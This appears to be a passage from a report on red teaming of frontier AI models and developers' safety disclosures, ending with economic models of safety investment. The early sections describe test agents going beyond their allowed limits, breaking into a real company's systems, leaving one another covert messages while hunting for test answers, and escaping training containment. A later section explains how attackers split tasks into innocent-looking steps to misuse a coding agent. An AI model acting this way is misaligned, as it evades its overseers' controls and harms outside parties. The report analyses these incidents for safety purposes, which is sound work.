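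Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, so these percentages shouldn't be treated as the two models' rates of misbehaviour. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that it had left online. AISI claims only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and a case report can support not much more than that. AISI doesn't know how often agents would behave like this elsewhere, or whether these agents understood that the people were real.

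eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes Anthropic's reply that the conditions were not representative of its production models and that no agent had escaped from a secure environment. AISI agrees on both points. But the second is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents had no need to escape when the testers had left the internet open.

OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations, accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. The target's made-up name matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real site, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise.

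OpenAI's own incident that month was much bigger. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents in the company's internal hacking tests got round the controls meant to keep them offline, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. Each was supposed to be working alone, but they had found ways to leave one another messages and shared what they discovered.

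Difficult tasks contributed to both incidents. AISI had misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to believe wrongly that the challenge had no permitted solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that can't succeed by permitted means evidently keep trying other means, at least when they have been trained to persist. AISI is adding checks that its tasks have a solution. That won't be possible for every test, because a test of the most advanced abilities needs some tasks that no model has yet solved.

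Both organisations had some warning. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough as models improved. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. They repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

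So at OpenAI, someone found the flaw before it caused harm outside the company, but the finding did not reach the people who could have acted on it. More red teaming would not have helped much with that communication problem.

### Testing the containment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold for longer. On 20 September, another research model got limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody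 stopped it by hand.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, a pause of 11 days according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it also used its strongest models to test its own defences. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that teams of agents used hundreds of billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and found many previously unknown weaknesses, which led to patches and tighter restrictions.

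This is red teaming of the environment around a model. Its advantage over most of the testing described so far is that the attackers are about as capable as the model the defences have to contain. OpenAI also gave some of them source code and documentation that a model in training would not normally have. If a well-informed attacker of equal skill fails, a model without that help will probably fail too. But the next model may be more skilful, so OpenAI has to repeat the test with each generation.

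The number of weaknesses found is better evidence about the old defences than about the repaired ones. OpenAI could better estimate what its agents miss by planting known flaws and counting how many the agents report. This would also help address the worry that a model with some reason to escape might hide the best route out.

In November OpenAI announced that it now trains its models offline and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. This figure isn't directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, because the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and the September delay came from an automatic shutdown that never happened. The more relevant change is that the system should now stop a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Deliberately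 triggering this shutdown from time to time would show whether it works.

### Misuse of released models

None of these incidents involved a criminal, although criminals are the main reason for most safeguards. There is good evidence that some criminals use released models. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* mentions that OpenAI had earlier disclosed attempts to automate malware campaigns with its models, and had banned suspicious accounts afterwards. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers and training competing models on them. A copied model might lack the original's safeguards.

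The most serious well-documented case dates from September 2025. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The agent did most of the work. The attackers got past its training by dividing the operation into innocent-looking steps and claiming to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences.

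That case somewhat weakens Moussouris's argument about Fable 5. She was right that Amazon's researchers had asked only what defenders ask, but real attackers have also presented their work as defence, and a classifier that processes one request at a time can't always distinguish them from defenders. A request that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence of a harmless purpose. This doesn't show that the government was right about the bypass, since the uplift still seems to have been small.

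Published cases are an unreliable guide to how much misuse there is. A developer can report only what it detects on its own service, and it chooses what to publish. An increase in reported cases may mean more misuse, better monitoring or a company that publishes more of what it finds. Developers see little or nothing of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

Developers could still learn something about how often red teams find jailbreaks before attackers do. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to help it detect new jailbreaks. Whenever a red team finds a jailbreak, the company could search the past month's records for anyone who had already used it. The share of jailbreaks with no earlier use in those records would measure this directly, though incompletely.

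## Company documents and interviews on investment and disclosure

Searching a month of traffic for earlier uses of each jailbreak would take staff time and computing. Outsiders can't tell how much that would add to what developers already spend on red teaming, because no major developer publishes a budget for it. The companies have released scattered figures for staff, hours, computing and prizes, but these don't add up to a total for any company and rarely allow a fair comparison between companies.

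### What developers have disclosed about spending

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. It didn't say how many people that was, and the count includes those who build defences as well as those who attack them. Anthropic had probably underestimated the work if it needed to double the team so late. If safeguards take about a year to prepare, as Gleave estimates, the newcomers could do more to test and tune existing defences than to build new ones.

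After the government suspended the model, Anthropic promised to have a team watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It gave no figures for any of these.

The news digest 1440, citing Fortune, reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has about 15 researchers, but gives no date for the figure.

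The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked nine developers in a survey how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety. Five returned the survey. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported more than ten, in a team that handles jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. OpenAI listed eight areas of work without saying how many people worked in any of them.

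| Resource | Developer | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Anthropic | Twice as many on cyber safeguards as a month earlier | The number of people |
| Staff | Anthropic | About 15 on the Frontier Red Team | The date, and all other teams |
| Staff | Z.ai | More than 10 on safety | How many of them attack models |
| Testers' time | Anthropic | Over 1,000 hours in the Fable 5 bounty | Time spent by staff and contractors |
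| Computing | OpenAI | Over 700,000 chip-hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | The price, and other kinds of testing |
| Prizes | Anthropic | $150,000 for two exercises on its first classifiers | Payments in later bounties |

Prizes are the easiest of these to compare but probably the least informative. At $200 an hour, participants' time in Anthropic's first classifier bounty would have cost between $640,000 and $1.5 million, but Anthropic paid $95,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, OpenAI's 700,000 chip-hours would cost $1.4 million, which is 28 times its top jailbreak reward. Ranking developers by prize money would therefore miss most of the effort. It would also combine rewards for different kinds of problems, since Meta's top reward of $30,000 is for privacy and security flaws rather than jailbreaks.

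OpenAI reported a much larger sum in its survey answers. In March 2026 its foundation committed to investing at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. That focus includes support for independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, and the foundation's other main cause is health, so red teams could receive a large share of the money or almost none.

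Even a company willing to disclose its red-teaming budget would struggle to produce a figure comparable with other companies', because the same person often both attacks a model and repairs it. Several people interviewed for *Organization Matters* described days when they planned attacks, ran them, wrote up the results and proposed fixes. A company that counted all of that work as red teaming would appear to spend far more than one that counted only the attacks. Outsiders would learn more from the hours each type of expert spent attacking the model, and the share of serious findings the developer fixed before release, than from a total in dollars.

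### How much time and access outside testers get

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. Other testers may have had much less. The answers also don't include how many people were testing, which affects how much they could do in that time.

Two or three weeks is enough time to find a serious flaw, since AISI and Trajectory Labs both made progress against Fable 5 within days. It may not be enough for the developer to fix the flaw and the testers to try again. AISI, for example, never got to retest GPT-5.5 with its final safeguards.

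Developers don't always control how much time outside testers spend on a model. The testing organisation METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Even a developer that offers generous terms may not find enough qualified testers, particularly if several companies release models in the same month.

OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version of the model with no safety training and no filters, while Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. None of the three reported letting outsiders retrain the model or work directly with its internal activity, though both were options in the survey. All three raised their usual request limits but did not remove them. These limits may matter more than the number of days of testing when an automated search needs hundreds of attempts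 per scenario.

The companies also differ on whether outside testing must finish before their own employees start using a model widely. Meta's did, whereas OpenAI's finished afterwards. OpenAI's order looks worse after the incidents of 2026, in which its models caused trouble before their public release. Employees sometimes catch failures that testers missed, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model in July, but in that case a small group of employees was enough to catch them.

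### What system cards disclose

The institute also compared the documents that developers published alongside their leading models, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines information from those documents with the companies' survey answers. SpaceXAI appears in the index under its earlier name, xAI.

| Developer and model | Named outside testers | Conclusion about biological and chemical weapons |
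|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Needs strong safeguards, but below the threshold for novel weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | High capability, below critical |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Below the company's alert threshold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and four others | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
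| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Benchmark scores, but no risk level |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | None published |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None published |

A good card lets readers follow the reasoning from test to decision. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get Opus 4.7 to help with known weapons. They found it good at combining published research but weak at anything that needed a new approach, and overconfident about whether its steps would work. Readers can judge Anthropic's conclusion against these findings. SpaceXAI published Grok 4.1's scores on tests of biology, chemistry and hacking but didn't assign the model a risk level, so readers can't tell what score would have led the company to stop the release.

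SpaceXAI has also disclosed less about outside testing. In the previous edition of the survey, the company said it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It didn't return the 2026 survey.

Even the fuller cards leave out expensive tests. The best way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which some people do a task with the model and others do it without. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has reported no randomised trial since GPT-5. A laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund included an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google reported none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. New models probably come out too quickly for a trial of each one. A developer can reasonably rely on an older trial if the new model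 is only slightly better, but doing so becomes harder to justify with each release.

Developers also disclose less about failed safeguards than about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 is unusually complete, because it reports both AISI's successful attack and the lack of a retest. Five months later, the company disclosed less about GPT-6 Astra, even though its defences had improved. The model's system card doesn't even give the number of hours its private testers worked.

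A model card may also not fully describe the product a reader is using. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. In the survey, the company chose the answer that its documentation described all such changes, but added that the model's card hadn't mentioned them. It justified this by saying that a fuller report on the previous model had covered changes of this kind. The changes may well have been harmless, but further training can undo a repair, and the card didn't tell readers that any changes had been made after testing.

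Outside testers could correct some of this by publishing their own accounts, as METR, AISI and SecureBio have done for OpenAI's models. METR added that OpenAI's redactions hadn't changed its conclusions. But OpenAI must approve anything testers publish about the period before release, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide what goes in their cards. The institute also looked for a developer that had paid outside experts to verify its internal safety tests by checking the data and the interpretation. It found no mention of this at any of the nine companies.

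### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the index, seven experts in AI research and governance, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, used this evidence to grade the companies in six domains, with 37 indicators in total. The risk assessment domain covers most of what this report calls red teaming: tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift trials, outside testing and bug bounties.

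| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| SpaceXAI | F | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Each expert gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

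Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven experts had graded every domain, about three of them could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by each raising its grade one step in a single domain. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too large to be explained by such small changes in grading.

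The index rewards disclosure, partly by design. The institute can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that it is true. A company that does good work but doesn't disclose it will score badly. One that ignores the survey loses credit both for the missing information and for not answering, because answering is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That may be a sensible position, but a company's view on it is not evidence about how well it tests its models.

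The risk assessment grade is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to jailbreak. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C+, for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When FAR.AI attacked the two models that summer, it found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and hundreds in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts graded how companies look for risks, while FAR.AI tested what the companies had done about them. Results like FAR.AI's are therefore a better first check for a buyer who wants a secure model.

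### Who can delay a release

A red team's findings matter more if somebody with authority over the launch has to consider them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to overrule the group.

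Some evidence suggests that the board committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee twice "formally requested a delay of models" and many other times asked for more information before its final review. This is better evidence than a written policy because it describes something the committee did. It would be more useful if we also knew which models these were, what the testers had found and whether the delay led to a repair.

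At Google DeepMind, the institute could not establish which internal body can halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. At SpaceXAI, it found no procedure that connects a bad test result to a decision about release. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model came close to certain limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A red team at such a company could find the danger it was looking for and still not stop the launch.

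A reorganisation can also change who hears about a finding, and outsiders may not be able to confirm that it has happened. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Readers could have judged the dispute for themselves if OpenAI had published the team's size and duties from before and after July.

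Companies may keep even alarming findings to themselves. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed a model to be too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind's policy leaves the decision to the company, which "aims" to share relevant information with governments when a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced.

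### What red-teamers say happens to their findings

Interviews can reveal pressures that company documents leave out. For *Organization Matters*, researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work at technology companies, outsourcing firms and universities, or on government projects. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had done the work for less than a year.

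Most interviewees described testing that began after the software existed, and four described testing that began just before release. By then, a serious finding may mean redesigning the product and missing the launch date. One red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win because it would save a lot of trouble later.

Another described an attack on weather prediction software. His team got into the system through a back door, shut off the sensors that supplied its data, and made it produce false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first liked the reports so much that they considered using them to promote the product on social media. Then they became furious and ordered the team to stop, even though it had done its job. The attackers disabled the features that their method relied on, but the defenders could not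 repair the underlying flaw.

The interviewees also described red teams with little power. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to red-teamers who spent their days with violent or pornographic material. One interviewee said that men who found the pornography distressing left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave that work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This treatment is unfair, and companies that continue it will keep losing experienced red-teamers.

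Some companies test only what a regulator will check. One expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to test whether the chatbot would produce any of them. An engineer at an online shopping company said her company would not be the least compliant in its industry, but "we'll aim to be the second least", because regulators were unlikely to single it out and the safest product would annoy customers.

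A manager made a different kind of mistake by telling a red-teamer to avoid attacks that were already public, because the engineers would have fixed them. Engineers don't always do so. For example, a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Old attacks take little effort to run, so a red team should try them before inventing new ones.

These accounts show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited many participants through other participants, each account gives only one side of a disagreement, and few of the interviewees seem to have worked on the models this report focuses on. Red-teamers whose findings were fixed promptly also have less memorable stories. The pressures are not unique to China, because any company that tests just before a launch gives its managers a reason to hope that the testers find nothing.

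The second study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, is about an earlier step, choosing what to test. Its researchers, some of them at IBM, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate the collections of hostile prompts that many red teams use. The practitioners' professional backgrounds affected whether they saw the job as exploring what a model might do or as sorting its answers into categories. Some wrote new prompts, while others adapted existing collections or drew on people's conversations with models.

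The researchers conclude that the practitioners tended to overlook who would be using a model, in what setting and over how long a conversation. Most existing prompt collections are in English and consist largely of single requests. Reusing them saves money, but a model that does well on them may still do badly with a user who writes in another language or makes the harmful request on the tenth message. The practitioner's choice of prompts therefore limits what the red team can find.

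### Is it security theatre?

In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* criticised AI red teaming as security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them safer. It mainly objected to people who present red teaming as an answer to every risk when they often haven't settled what to test, how to report the results or what to do about them.

*Organization Matters* borrows two ideas from organisational theory that make the charge more precise. A company can adopt a policy without carrying it out, or it can faithfully carry out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. SpaceXAI's thresholds look like an example of the first problem, because no procedure connects them to a release decision. Checking a chatbot against a list of forbidden words looks like an example of the second, if the aim is to protect users. Both problems are hard to see from outside, because the company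 can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed its model.

Defenders of red teaming can argue that an imperfect test is still useful if the developer repairs the flaws it finds. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 missed some that AISI found, but OpenAI's repairs stopped the best one the search had found. The argument doesn't apply to the developer that had no plans to fix the universal jailbreak Gleave reported.

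The charge therefore seems right about some companies and wrong about others, and the best way to tell them apart is to check whether a company has ever changed anything because of a bad result. OpenAI has at least made repairs, and Kolter's testimony suggests that safety reviews have also delayed its releases. Anthropic has redesigned its classifiers twice in response to attacks and rising costs. Comparable public evidence is scarce for SpaceXAI and DeepSeek.

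A company that fixes the problems its tests find can still describe those tests to the public mainly to look good. A reader can't judge a model's safety from a claim such as "Outside experts spent 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak" without knowing who the experts were, what they were allowed to try and what they found short of a universal jailbreak. Embarrassing details, such as OpenAI's admission about the missing retest of GPT-5.5, are better evidence of good faith, because a company interested only in appearances would have left them out.

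## Economic models of investment under competition

Developers don't publish their red-teaming budgets, so outsiders can't check whether they spend enough. Economists can still model how much a company would spend if it cared only about profit, and how competition would change that amount. None of the models below uses data on what AI developers spend. Some predict that competition makes products safer, and others predict the opposite, so they are mainly useful for identifying which assumptions lead to each prediction.

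### One firm on its own

The usual starting point is a model of computer security spending that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. A firm's expected loss is the cost of a breach multiplied by its probability. Spending reduces the expected loss, but each additional dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The firm does best to stop when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

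Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million through misuse of its model, in lawsuits and lost customers. If it spends *z* million dollars on finding and fixing flaws, the expected loss falls to 20/(*z* + 1) million. The first million halves the loss, while the fourth reduces it only from $5 million to $4 million and barely pays for itself. The developer's total cost is

20/(*z* + 1) + *z*

This is lowest where its slope is zero:

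−20/(*z* + 1)² + 1 = 0, so *z* = √20 − 1 ≈ 3.5

The developer spends about $3.5 million and accepts a remaining expected loss of about $4.5 million.

Now suppose the harm to society as a whole, including the developer's own loss, is ten times larger. With 200 in place of 20, the best spending for society is √200 − 1, or about $13.1 million. Because of the externality, the developer spends $9.7 million less than this. Spending the extra $9.7 million would prevent almost $31 million of harm, but the developer would pay the full amount and reduce its own losses by only about $3 million.

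| Share of the harm that the developer bears | Its spending | Harm remaining | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.5 million | $44.7 million | $48.2 million |
| 25% | $6.1 million | $28.3 million | $34.4 million |
| 50% | $9.0 million | $20.0 million | $29.0 million |
| 100% | $13.1 million | $14.1 million | $27.3 million |

On this curve, making the developer bear half of the harm achieves more than 90% of the possible improvement. The result depends on the curve and on the developer being able to pay, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than the company owns.

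Red teaming fits this model imperfectly, because finding a flaw doesn't reduce the loss unless somebody repairs the flaw. Majumdar and Chavan treat the two activities separately in a second model, which has one defender and one attacker. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws before an attack and how much on repairing the system quickly after one. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. Finding more flaws makes a successful attack less likely, while faster repair shortens it, and both reduce what the attacker can expect to gain. Depending on the costs, the defender does best to spend on both, one or neither.

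In some of the simulations, faster repair made successful attacks shorter but no rarer. That would still help a company a lot if its agents were leaking data. It would help much less if an attacker needed only one useful answer about a weapon, because the developer can't take the answer back.

### Competing customers and a shared provider

Many companies reach the public through other businesses, which build products on a developer's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider and several competing business customers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. The chatbot saves them money but occasionally causes trouble, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Events happen in this order:

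1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, by collecting data for safety training. Red teaming is one way to collect it.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the price of access.
3. Each business decides how much safety work of its own to add.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Accidents cost the businesses money but don't directly cost the provider anything. Everyone knows what the others did at earlier stages. Accidents become rarer as safety data grows, along a curve with the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and assumes that the AI model isn't useful enough to let one business drive the others out of the market.

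Under these assumptions, competing businesses usually invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because they have only moved from one agency to another.

How much more they invest depends on the number of businesses, *m*, and on how easily one product replaces another, *γ*, which runs from 0 to 1. With the same curve as in the $20 million example, Tsoy's formulas imply that each business aims for a safety level that exceeds the profit-maximising one by a factor of

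√[(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)]

For five businesses and a *γ* of 0.5, the factor is about 1.53.

Businesses that compete choose a higher safety level than the same businesses would as a cartel, but adding competitors can still lower it. With more rivals, each business has fewer sales and so fewer accidents to prevent. In the same example, going from two businesses to ten lowers the safety level that each aims for by about a third.

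The provider's safety work helps every customer at once, so it is good value for the industry, but the provider pays for it before negotiating prices and then has to share the benefit. Suppose the provider charges a subscription, has the same bargaining power as each customer, and must quadruple its data to double customers' protection. While customers are still adding safety work of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

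More red teaming by the provider might not make the final products safer. Customers in this model aim for a fixed level of safety, so they reduce the protection they add themselves by exactly as much as the provider contributes. Total protection rises only once customers have stopped investing, which can happen when one provider serves many customers. Until then, the provider's extra work mostly avoids duplicated effort.

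Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. Transferring part of the customers' existing liability to the provider raises the price of access to cover it but changes nothing else. New liability generally increases investment, unless most of the added cost comes from accidents that safety work can't prevent.

The assumption that providers lose nothing directly is too strong for the largest developers. Anthropic lost all sales of Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of one reported flaw. A developer that fears a similar loss has a reason to invest in red teaming even if its business customers won't pay for it.

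### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a similar chain with one general-purpose developer and one specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals. Both can improve the product's safety and performance, and they share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from the developer's model, the specialist's finished product or both.

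In their simplest example, the two companies split the revenue equally and have identical costs. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. The table below shows the effects of different rules, calculated from their formulas. It includes only profits from safety, because performance adds the same amount in every row.

| Minimum required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
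|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the finished product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 from the model and 1 from the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule in the second row makes the product less safe, even though the product already met the standard without it. Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that adds nothing ends up with an unsafe product that earns less. With the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.4 on its own if the developer adds nothing, so the developer can stop contributing and still share the revenue.

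The rules in the last row double the safety level, and both companies earn more. The companies would have liked to agree on this level from the start, but without a rule binding both, neither could trust the other to keep a promise that cost it money.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, apparently because customers in Tsoy's model top up the provider's work to a fixed level even without a rule, so a rule below that level gives the provider no new opportunity to rely on them. Which economic model is closer to reality therefore depends on whether a hospital supplier does more testing when it receives a less safe AI model. If it does, weak rules are probably harmless, but if it runs the same tests as always, the danger Laufer and colleagues identified is real.

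### Racing for a large prize

A developer that comes second in a race to transform the economy might lose almost everything, while a travel agency with a slightly worse chatbot loses some customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

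A simple calculation helps explain why speed becomes the better investment as the race gets more crowded. Suppose all firms start out equally fast, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. If one of two firms becomes 10% faster, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. If one of ten firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of about 9%. However many rivals a firm has, its own safety work matters only if it wins.

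Competing firms may keep racing even when they risk a catastrophe. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 1,000. A firm with no rivals would quit, because its expected result from continuing is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If three rivals will continue anyway, a firm that quits still expects to lose 200. If it stays, it has a one in four chance of being the winner, so its expected result is 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −180. All four therefore race, although each would prefer that nobody did. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as saying that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

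Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources increases the risk from AGI when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Below that level, more resources make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many competitors and increase it when there are few.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a slightly more hopeful conclusion about a race between two firms. In its model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and its probability rises as AI advances beyond the level that safety research can handle. Two equally advanced firms can both pause when they are only slightly past that level, but they race when they are further past it. It is also possible that both firms always race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

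### Whether to wait for the test results

Racing can also affect when a company releases a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that each choose whether to release a product now or test it first. If a released product proves unsafe, its developer pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A developer that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

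Suppose two developers each have a product with a 52% chance of being unsafe, and the correlation between the two risks is 0.5. A safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods if it is the only one on the market, and an unsafe one loses $100 million. A safety test is free and always right, but it takes one period. A developer with no rival would wait for the result, because releasing the product untested would lose $4 million on average in the first period and reveal nothing that the test wouldn't.

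Going first has an additional benefit when there is a rival, but only if both products turn out to be safe, which has a probability of about 36%. The size of that benefit depends on how much of the market the leader keeps.

| Leader's share of the market | Expected gain from going first | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $1.8 million | Both wait for the test |
| 60% | $3.6 million | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects |
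| 80% | $10.7 million | Both release untested |

At 60%, a developer that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because releasing alone costs $4 million. If it expects the rival to release, it will release too, because sharing the market halves that cost. At 80%, both release, and each earns about $28 million over the two periods instead of the $30 million it could have earned by waiting. When the two technologies are more alike, they are more often both safe, so this kind of race becomes more likely.

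Competition can also make developers too slow to release. If two companies' products are very similar, each can learn whether its own is safe from the other's release, so each may wait for the other to take the risk. This happens when testing is fairly uninformative and the companies would earn more in total by releasing early.

Test quality matters even without a rival. If both periods count equally, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe products has no effect on a lone developer's decision. The developer learns more from releasing the product than from testing it, so it releases the product if the risk is low enough and otherwise abandons it. A weak red team may therefore fail to delay a launch even when management takes its findings seriously.

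Learning by release makes sense for problems like the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days, but much less sense for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Choi and colleagues also leave out much of the value of red teaming, because the developers in their model can't repair a product that fails its test. They acknowledge that they do not model how much developers invest in safety.

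### Why the models disagree

| Model | What the firms decide | Who bears the loss | Effect of more competition | How it treats red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon–Loeb | Security spending | The firm, in part | No rivals | As part of security spending |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Spending on discovery and repair | The defender | No rivals | Directly |
| Tsoy | Amount of safety data | Business customers | More safety than a cartel would choose, but sometimes less in total | As one source of data |
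| Laufer and colleagues | Safety and performance | Both firms, through lower revenue | Not modelled | As part of a single safety level |
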